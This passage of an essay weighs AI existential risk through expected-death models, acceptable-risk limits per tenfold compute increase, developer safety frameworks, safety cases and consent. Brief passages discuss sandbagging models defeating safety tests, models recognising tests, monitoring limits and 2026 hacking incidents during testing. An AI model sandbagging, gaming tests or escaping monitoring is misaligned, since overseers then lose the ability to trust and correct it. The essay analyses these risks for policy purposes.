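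Other existential risks belong in the calculation too. Ord's estimates for the risks other than AI, which Miller cited, add up to about 9 percent for the century, or 0.09 percent a year. If a safe superintelligence would remove all of these dangers, each year without it would add about 7 million expected deaths, roughly a ninth as many as ordinary mortality. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs such background dangers against the one-time risk of launching superintelligence. In his model, waiting is best as long as safety work raises the chance of a good launch faster than the other dangers reduce humanity's chance of surviving until then. He was surprised by how easily taking a risk of a few percent could be rational. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk than is good for humanity.

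### What economic growth is worth

Most of what AI companies promise is wealth, which is harder to convert into lives. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, converts it using the amounts of money people accept for bearing risk. He estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, or six times what that person consumes in a year. He supposes that AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, though he says these risk figures are made up. The risk is then equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so running the AI is worthwhile. At a 2 percent annual risk, the equivalent loss is 12 percent, so it is best to stop at once.

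With the lower risk, how long to continue depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from further growth. In Jones's model, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. If the value of extra money falls slowly (log utility), they reach that point after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have accepted a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. If it falls faster, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent. If it falls faster still, the total risk is 2 percent. Even infinite wealth hardly changes the last two results, because in those cases there is a limit to how much money can benefit anyone.

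At the pace from GPT-4 to Astra, a 7 percent risk per tenfold increase in compute is about 3.4 percent a year. By Jones's rule, AI would have to add roughly 20 percent a year to consumption to justify that risk. No large economy has ever sustained growth that fast. If the risk were 1 in 10,000 per increase, adding 0.03 percent a year to consumption would be enough. People who disagree about whether growth justifies the risk therefore disagree almost entirely about the probability.

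Longer lives are the exception because, as Jones points out, they are "in the same units" as the risk, and extra years of life don't lose value as quickly as extra money does. If AI greatly reduces mortality, large risks can be worth taking again. The results are also sensitive to details of the calculation. Houlden extended the model from *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) and later found an error in his code. In the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

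*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) presents a second model, which estimates the value of safety on the assumption that people will build AI anyway. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual output per person. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

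The best amount to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, safety spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Applied to the whole world, that cut would prevent about 26 million expected deaths. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them.

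One of the zero results comes from changing only the risk, to 0.1 percent. That would still mean 8 million expected deaths worldwide, but optimal spending in Jones's model is zero because the first dollar would save only about 30 cents' worth of lives. This result depends on his assumption that even spending a whole year of GDP on safety would leave most of the risk in place. If a few cheap precautions could remove part of the risk, they would be worth buying even at 0.1 percent.

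### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make existential risk an academic subject, which makes his 2026 paper a surprising one. In it Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He considers only the interests of people alive today. On average they have about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it with a risk *x* of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if

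> (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. With a gain of only 20 years instead of 1,360, the limit is 33 percent.

Life-years and deaths can give very different pictures of the same risk. At a 97 percent risk, expected deaths are 7.8 billion, and average life-years rise only because a 3 percent chance of an enormously long life adds so much to the average. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He therefore adds models in which extra years gradually lose some of their value, but this does not change the general result.

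He then asks how long to wait if safety work lowers the risk over time. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delay is about eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year. If the risk starts at 1 or 5 percent and falls at the same rate, launching immediately is best.

These short delays depend heavily on a simplification. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom assumes that 1 in 40 people dies every year, which would be 200 million deaths a year. His own daily figure implies 62 million, because most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. In his model, the first year of waiting cuts the risk from 20 to 18 percent, a gain of 2 percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people die that year and lose an 80 percent chance of being saved, a loss of 2 points, so waiting is barely worthwhile.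 At the actual death rate, the loss is only about 0.6 points, and waiting is clearly worthwhile. Putting today's death rate into the same formula lengthens the best delay from eight months to 11 years. That is somewhat too long, since the death rate would rise as people aged, but the true answer is much closer to a decade than to eight months. For a starting risk of 7 percent, the best delay changes from nothing to about 13 months.

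In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best approach is to move quickly until superintelligence is nearly ready, then pause for months or a few years while researchers study the real system. This would be an argument for allowing the next tenfold increase and delaying the release. It holds only if the finished model is safe to keep in a laboratory, but the hacking incidents of 2026 happened during testing. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm, for example if chips and methods kept improving during the pause and allowed a sudden jump when it ended. The delay could then reduce risk much less than planned, or even increase it.

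In his 2026 reply, *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that people care about more than their own lifespan. He thinks an ordinary person would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He gives no survey evidence, but the claim is plausible because people usually prefer safe outcomes to gambles. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote the calculation to support acceleration, although it leaves out nearly all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom answered that he would defend its standpoint only as one part of a more complicated view, not as the correct one overall.

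### When future generations count

Häggström also objects that Bostrom left out everyone who has not been born. In earlier work, Bostrom had estimated that at least 10^16 people could still live on Earth. Häggström uses this number in the one-in-a-million example, which raises the expected deaths from 8,000 to 10 billion. These are mostly lives that would never begin, and philosophers disagree about whether preventing a life is a loss comparable to a death. If it is, every figure in this section for the harm of extinction becomes about 1.25 million times larger.

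Deaths during a delay don't grow in the same way, because humanity continues after them. If those ordinary deaths were the only harm, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by about 6 in a billion. But waiting also leaves humanity exposed to other existential risks, which threaten the same future people. Ord's figures imply that these risks total 0.09 percent a year. If superintelligence would remove them, a year's delay has to lower the risk from AI by about 0.09 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is about an eighth of the 0.73 points needed when only people alive today count and superintelligence would save them all.

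Häggström is sympathetic to this way of counting but now considers it an impractical detour. He sees no need to argue about people a million years from now when AI might kill everyone alive by 2030. He is right that if the risk is several percent, existing lives are reason enough for caution, unless one also accepts Bostrom's assumptions about medicine. Under those assumptions, the decision depends largely on whether future people count.

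Thorstad, who criticised the use of cumulative risk, also disputes the size of the future at stake. In *High risk, low reward*, which Riley Harris summarises, he starts from a simple model in which every century has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future, counting only centuries that humanity survives, is

> *v* × (1 − *r*) + *v* × (1 − *r*)² + … = *v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*

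If the risk stays at 20 percent per century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries, and removing the risk for this century alone raises that to five. If the risk stays at 2 percent, removing it for this century raises the expected number from 49 to 50. The gain is one century in both cases, so a cut of one percentage point is worth a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20 percent and half a century when it is 2 percent. Each point is worth less when the risk stays high because, even if humanity survives this century, something else will probably destroy it soon afterwards.

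This greatly reduces Bostrom's 10^16. At 10 billion people per century, it would take a million centuries for that many people to live. Four centuries would contain 40 billion people, which is five times the present population, while 10^16 is more than a million times the present population. People who believe both that the risk is very high now and that the future is enormous must also assume that the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Philosophers call this assumption the *time of perils*.

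Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a fall. Humanity may become wiser, richer societies may spend more on safety, or people may settle other planets. None convinces him, and he points out that other planets would offer little protection from a misaligned AI. A reader of Harris's summary complained that the main reason is that a safe superintelligence might end the other dangers, and that Thorstad had dealt with it in a footnote. Another reader replied that this idea is popular in a few circles but unproven. The same disagreement applies to training compute. If six more tenfold increases, each with a 7 percent risk, lead to lasting safety, getting through the next one safely is worth a great deal. If the increases and their risks never end, humanity gets through only about 13 more on average, and removing the risk from the next one raises that average by only one.

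### Tiny probabilities and huge stakes

Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as believers even if they doubt that God exists, because the possible reward is infinite. *Pascal's mugging* is a modern version with finite numbers. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to save a trillion lives by magic. If you think there is one chance in a hundred billion he is telling the truth, handing over the wallet saves ten lives on average. If you trust him less than that, he can promise more. Anyone who always acts on the probability multiplied by the number of lives can be robbed this way, yet it is hard to say when a probability is small enough to ignore.

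Most published estimates for AI are far from that point. A 7 percent or 1 percent risk of killing a patient is large enough for a surgeon to consider, and so is the 0.4 percent that Dickens gave for the next generation of models. Miller's 1 in 10,000 is also a risk people ordinarily act on, since they wear seat belts on journeys that are much less likely to kill them. At these probabilities, the large number of people affected makes the decision more important without making the reasoning strange.

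Häggström begins to hesitate at one in a million, and some published figures are lower. The low end of the tournament's forecasts came to about 1 in 6 million per tenfold increase, and college graduates who answered in the form "1 in X" gave a median of 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI this century. With 8 billion people, a 1 in 30 million chance is still about 270 expected deaths, so it can't be rounded down to zero. But, as with the particle accelerators, an error in the argument is far more likely than the disaster, so it makes more sense to look for errors than to multiply the probability by the population.

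The Manhattan Project faced such a case. Some of its physicists worried that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A report concluded that this was very unlikely but ended by calling further work "highly desirable". By then the project had already carried out the test, in July 1945. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people who decided to go ahead did not know this. An expected-death calculation would have given them little help, because its result would have depended entirely on whether the physics was right.

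The problem becomes severe when the calculation includes very large future populations. Some of Bostrom's estimates include people in other galaxies or minds running on computers, and Häggström notes that with these estimates even a risk of 10^-30 can come to trillions of expected deaths. Following that result would rule out even ordinary actions such as crossing a street.

Pascal's mugging can also affect people who believe the total risk is high, if their own influence on it is tiny. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives. The arithmetic is correct, since a reduction of 10^-8 multiplied by 10^16 future lives is 100 million. But a donor who hopes to achieve such a reduction is relying on a very small probability of making any difference, even if the risk is 7 percent. A government that could stop every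 leading developer might change the risk by whole percentage points, so it can't dismiss the calculation as Pascal's mugging.

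## Setting a limit for each increase

Someone who has estimated the risk of the next tenfold increase still has to decide how much risk is too much. The *acceptable-risk limit* is the highest probability of catastrophe at which a decision-maker would still go ahead. In his February 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined one such limit, the "Faust parameter", as the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2 percent.

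Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the risk of extinction a person would accept from continued AI development as a whole. The difference matters because the limit a person sets depends on what they get in return. Aaronson was thinking of the true theory of quantum gravity and an explanation of consciousness. Someone might accept a 2 percent risk for those and far less for a better coding assistant.

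Some readers mistook Aaronson's limit for his estimate of the risk. He separated the two in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, but his estimate was also about 2 percent. He thought AI was at least as likely to be central to saving humanity as to ending it, and favoured going ahead "with extreme caution". An estimate equal to the limit leaves no room for error, and this one had a weak basis. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson joked that he had taken the geometric mean of the 50 percent his rationalist friends might consider sane and the 0.1 percent his other friends might.

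### Dividing the limit

Häggström warns against applying the limit separately to each model. If 2 percent is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6, for GPT-7 and for each new version of Claude and Gemini. Humanity's chance of surviving *n* such releases is 0.98^*n*, so extinction becomes more likely than not with the 35th release, when that chance falls from 50.3 to 49.3 percent. Anthropic alone released at least six models between June and November 2026, and at that rate it would reach 35 releases in about three years.

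The earlier formula for dividing a total risk equally can also set a limit for each increase. If the total limit is 2 percent, the limit is 0.34 percent for each of six increases, or 1 percent for each of the two that seem likely by the end of 2030. Tallinn's 7 percent is about 21 times the limit for six increases, and even the bottom of his range is three times that limit.

Equal shares work only if the number of increases is known in advance. If developers planned for six increases at 0.34 percent each and then took eight, the total risk would reach 2.7 percent. A safer scheme gives each increase half of the remaining allowance, so the first may carry 1 percent, the second 0.5 and the third 0.25. The total then stays below 2 percent however many increases follow. Developers would have to keep getting better at safety or stop. That is reasonable if the danger grows with each increase, but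 the limits would be strictest for the models that could be most useful.

The 0.34 percent also has to cover everyone who trains a model in the new range. If five developers do so and their risks are independent, each may add only about 0.07 percent. The 2 percent must also cover risks that don't depend on larger training runs, such as those from better methods or more copies of old models.

Aaronson's definition suggests that a decision-maker shouldn't allow herself a new 2 percent risk after each safe increase. He was willing to accept 2 percent once, in exchange for all the answers, so a developer who has delivered a sixth of them can't justify the full 2 percent again for the next sixth. She may feel that she has her whole 2 percent back because the risk she took is in the past, but if she reasons this way every time, she ends up with Häggström's 35 releases.

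### Trinity and the particle colliders

Physicists may have set a limit of this kind during the Second World War. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, who had directed the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago. By her account, he said he would have stopped the project if the chance of a nuclear explosion destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, later disputed the story, saying the calculations had shown that igniting the atmosphere was impossible. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance would have meant some 7,000 expected deaths. A limit of 0.34 percent allows more than a thousand times as much risk.

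Bethe's objection fits the method the physicists used. They compared how fast fusing nitrogen would release energy with how fast the hot air would radiate it away. The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered, even on assumptions that favoured ignition. This gives a safety margin instead of a probability. The main remaining danger was that the argument contained a mistake, and the Castle Bravo test nine years later showed that bomb physicists could make serious mistakes.

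Reviewers of particle colliders could also point to natural experiments. Cosmic rays strike the Earth with more energy than the particles in the Large Hadron Collider, and CERN's reviewers calculated in 2008 that these collisions had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's entire research programmes. They concluded that there was no danger, so they did not need to say what level of danger would be acceptable.

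AI developers can't make either kind of argument, because they have no established theory of when a model becomes dangerous and no natural experiments to learn from. A method for reading a model's goals from the numbers inside it might eventually provide a safety margin like the one for Trinity. AI developers can also lower the risk from a new model by training, testing and guarding it carefully, whereas the bomb physicists could not change whether the atmosphere could ignite.

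### Choosing when there is only a range

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of the next increase at 1 to 50 percent and another puts it at 0.01 to 1 percent. If the limit is 0.34 percent, every value in the first range is too high, so the increase should not go ahead. The second range includes values below and above the limit, so the decision depends on the rule for choosing a value from that range.

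An example with invented numbers shows how. A decision-maker whose limit is 0.34 percent regards the benefits of the full increase as worth exactly that much risk. She could also take a smaller step, a threefold increase with extra tests, which would bring half the benefits and 30 percent of the risk. If *r* is the risk of the full increase in percent, the net values of her options, in percentage points of risk, are

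> full increase = 0.34 − *r*
>
> smaller step = 0.17 − 0.3 × *r*
>
> stopping = 0

If she acts on the worst case, she sets *r* to 1. The full increase is then worth −0.66 and the smaller step −0.13, so she stops.

If she acts on an average, she has to decide how to spread her belief over the range. An even spread on a logarithmic scale has a mean of 0.21 percent, which makes the full increase worth 0.13 and the smaller step 0.11, so she chooses the full increase. An even spread on an ordinary scale has a mean of about 0.5 percent, which makes the full increase worth −0.17 and the smaller step 0.02.

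She can also look for an option that does reasonably well across the whole range. One way is to choose the option with the lowest maximum *regret*, where regret is the amount by which an option falls short of what would have been best. If the risk is 0.01 percent, the full increase is best, and her regret is 0.33 for stopping and 0.16 for the smaller step. If the risk is 1 percent, stopping is best, and her regret is 0.66 for the full increase and 0.13 for the smaller step. The smaller step has the lowest maximum regret, at 0.16.

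| Rule | 0.01 to 1 percent | 1 to 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Stop | Stop |
| Average, even on a logarithmic scale | Full increase | Stop |
| Average, even on an ordinary scale | Smaller step, narrowly | Stop |
| Lowest maximum regret | Smaller step | Stop |

For the higher range, the rules would give different results only for someone with a much higher limit. A person willing to accept a 15 percent risk from the next increase would allow it if they used the logarithmic average of 12.5 percent, but not if they used the ordinary average of 25.5 percent or the worst case of 50 percent.

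Under the worst-case rule, whoever sets the top of the range controls the decision. The rule can also overlook the worst case of stopping. Aaronson gives the example of the campaign against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. The campaigners feared meltdowns and the spread of nuclear weapons, but he argues that by making nuclear power more expensive, they increased the world's reliance on fossil fuels and so helped to cause the climate crisis. Using an average avoids this one-sidedness, but here the answer depends on the shape of the probability distribution, and nobody has good evidence for either shape.

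The regret rule's recommendation depends on which options are compared. Without the smaller step, the recommendation would have been to stop. For the lower range I would still choose the smaller step, because it does reasonably well at both ends of that range and can produce evidence before anyone commits to the rest. OpenAI took a similar course after the Hugging Face break-in. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained at a smaller scale to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". It lifted the hold on 28 August, ten days after announcing it. A smaller run gives less warning if the dangerous ability appears suddenly at the larger scale.

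### What developers use instead of a probability

OpenAI and Anthropic tie their decisions to what a model can do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "High" capability as the level at which a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" as the level at which it could open up new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development. OpenAI was still using these levels in September 2026, when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. It has never attached a probability to "sufficiently", so an outsider can't tell whether the company's limit is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

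The framework also has a gap in the area that most worries Tallinn. OpenAI sets these levels only for risks that it considers measurable and that meet its other criteria. These risks include AI self-improvement, but the 2025 version puts sandbagging, autonomous replication and undermining safeguards in a separate category for further research. Häggström reads the treatment of sandbagging as close to an admission that the tests don't work, since a sandbagging model can make any of the other results look safe.

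Anthropic relies more on judgement. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months and keeps a public roadmap of planned safety work. Senior executives, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve large advances in capability. Anthropic also has one list of what it will do alone and another of what it thinks every developer should have to do. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. He points out that if the second list describes what safety requires, then by Anthropic's own account doing less is not enough.

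Some developers have used increases in compute to decide when to run new tests. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, aimed for them after every sixfold increase. Either rule would have guaranteed a check partway through a tenfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic now schedules its reports by date, which at the pace from GPT-4 to Astra would produce between four and eight reports for each tenfold increase in raw compute. Governments use compute mainly to decide whom to regulate. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers above 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 does so above 10^26. Astra, at nearly 10^27, is already past both thresholds, so neither would trigger a new check on the way to 10^28.

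OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, proposes a different trigger. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, defined mainly by *perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the power of the training loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it had eight equally likely options. Perplexity falls with better pre-training methods as well as with more compute, so a developer couldn't avoid the threshold by training more efficiently.

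Such a limit would be difficult to enforce, however. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI has published its own scores, but it calculated them on internal code that outsiders can't check. A tenfold increase in compute would lower perplexity by only about 5 percent, assuming the exponent of 0.05 used earlier and a removable error of 0.5. Two companies' scores could easily differ by more than that because they tested on different texts.

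According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Pachocki had already called for developers to agree on how much their monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on improved monitoring because it has found more capable models harder to monitor. Monitoring is a sensible place to start, but a developer could monitor a model well and still be unable to stop it.

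### Safety cases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to document a run's safety before continuing any frontier training that uses reinforcement learning. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation should ideally be a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making the argument as rigorous for AI as in those fields would be hard. Aircraft regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and manufacturers can support such a figure with tests of individual parts and records of millions of flights.

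The developer has to explain how it will train the model to behave well, contain it and monitor it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether a model recognises tests and stop the run if this recognition reaches a set level. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* says that a colleague outside the team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the team has to answer. The head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically.

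The dissenting report is a good answer to Ord and colleagues' warning about flawed safety arguments, but every reviewer with a veto works for the company. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer could put most of a tenfold increase in compute into pre-training without a safety case.

OpenAI soon put part of this into practice. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. It also considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. Its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

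A safety case could also give a numerical estimate of the risk. Suppose a developer starts from Tallinn's estimate of 7 percent and has to reduce the risk to 0.34 percent. If a dangerous model causes a catastrophe 20 percent of the time, the developer must lower the chance that its model is dangerous from 35 percent to 1.7 percent. Four independent passes on the safety test described earlier would be enough. But if one dangerous model in five can recognise every test of this kind and pass as often as a safe one, no number of passes will bring the risk below 1.9 percent. A regulator who set a limit of 0.34 percent would therefore have to ask for another kind of evidence.

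### Who has to prove what

In his memoirs, Compton described a stricter rule than three in a million. He wrote that nobody should make the bombs unless the physicists reached a firm conclusion that the bombs could not explode the air or the sea. Häggström would put the same burden of proof on AI developers, who should convincingly demonstrate before deployment that the risk is small. He thinks they have failed, and puts the present risk well into double-digit percentages. He declines to name his own Faust parameter, but says it is far below his estimate of the present risk and far above 10^-30.

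Aaronson put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI. When people asked who gave OpenAI the right to release language models, he replied that nobody gave earlier entrepreneurs permission to release the printing press, electricity or the car. He thought curiosity should outweigh fear until language models caused at least 0.001 percent of the harm people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. He also worried that if critics called every rude chatbot a dangerous failure, the public would stop listening before the real dangers arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise think anyone who restricts other people's freedom should have to justify the restriction.

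Aaronson wrote this three months after ChatGPT's release, when he believed it had killed nobody. Since then, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, eight states have sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others. His test works for harms like these, which people can count and compare with the harms from cars, but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to act on the result.

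Neither developers nor governments can prove whether the risk of the next tenfold increase is above or below 0.34 percent, so requiring developers to prove that it is lower would prevent the run, while requiring a government to prove that it is higher would allow it. Dario Amodei's proposals to Congress would shift the burden of proof at a threshold. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that developers would have to assess the risks of both training and releasing models. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block training or use if capabilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safety. Companies would remain liable for any harm even if they had followed the rules.

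He also wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to help build the next one. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own. The gap shows how much competition affects what a company will do voluntarily, which is one of the better arguments for a law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, regardless of what safeguards its developer can show.

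Other people are trying to shift the burden through the courts. In November 2026, a group of non-profits sued five developers in San Francisco, seeking an order to stop them from developing more advanced models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, the plaintiffs argue that the companies know they have no reliable method of controlling their systems. Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider brought a similar case in Hawaii in 2008, and an American appeals court rejected it because a speculative fear gave them no right to sue. The AI plaintiffs have more evidence, since they can cite actual break-ins and the defendants' own warnings. Florida has asked a judge for a narrower order that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight.

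### Whose consent

In medicine, the rule of consent forbids a doctor to expose a patient to a risk the patient has refused. Häggström considers applying this rule to AI and finds that it doesn't transfer well. If every person on Earth had a veto, one refusal would stop any project that affected everybody, and most of the technology that made people richer would never have gone ahead. If a majority could decide for everyone, the minority would bear a risk it had rejected, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks nobody should call that informed consent.

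The same difficulty applies to choosing a limit. Miller would accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 for each new GPT, while Aaronson's 2 percent, spread over six increases, allows 34 times as much for each. Using the lowest limit anyone holds would effectively give every person a veto, while using the median would expose half the population to more risk than they would accept.

Häggström settles for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. Writing in 2025, he saw no such elections. The 2026 American midterms came somewhat closer. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Democratic victories and public concern about AI had made safety legislation more likely, although people also voted on many other issues.

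OpenAI has accepted part of this argument. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, the company said in September that whether to let AI improve itself without human involvement must depend on "informed democratic choices". In November it added that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. But in June it had proposed that the federal agency that tests AI models should recommend precautions but not approve or block releases, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The policy analyst Dean Ball welcomed the idea of a civilian agency that would not turn into a licensing authority. Under that arrangement, the company could release a model even after the public learned that it had exceeded its limit.

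American voters are also only about 4 percent of the people at risk, even if every US resident is counted as a voter. Häggström therefore wants binding international agreements soon after American regulation. The Trump administration has resisted large-scale regulation for fear of falling behind China. Häggström replies that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be keener than American ones to destroy the world. This is a reason to think an agreement is possible, but Chinese leaders may also put the risk far lower than he does.
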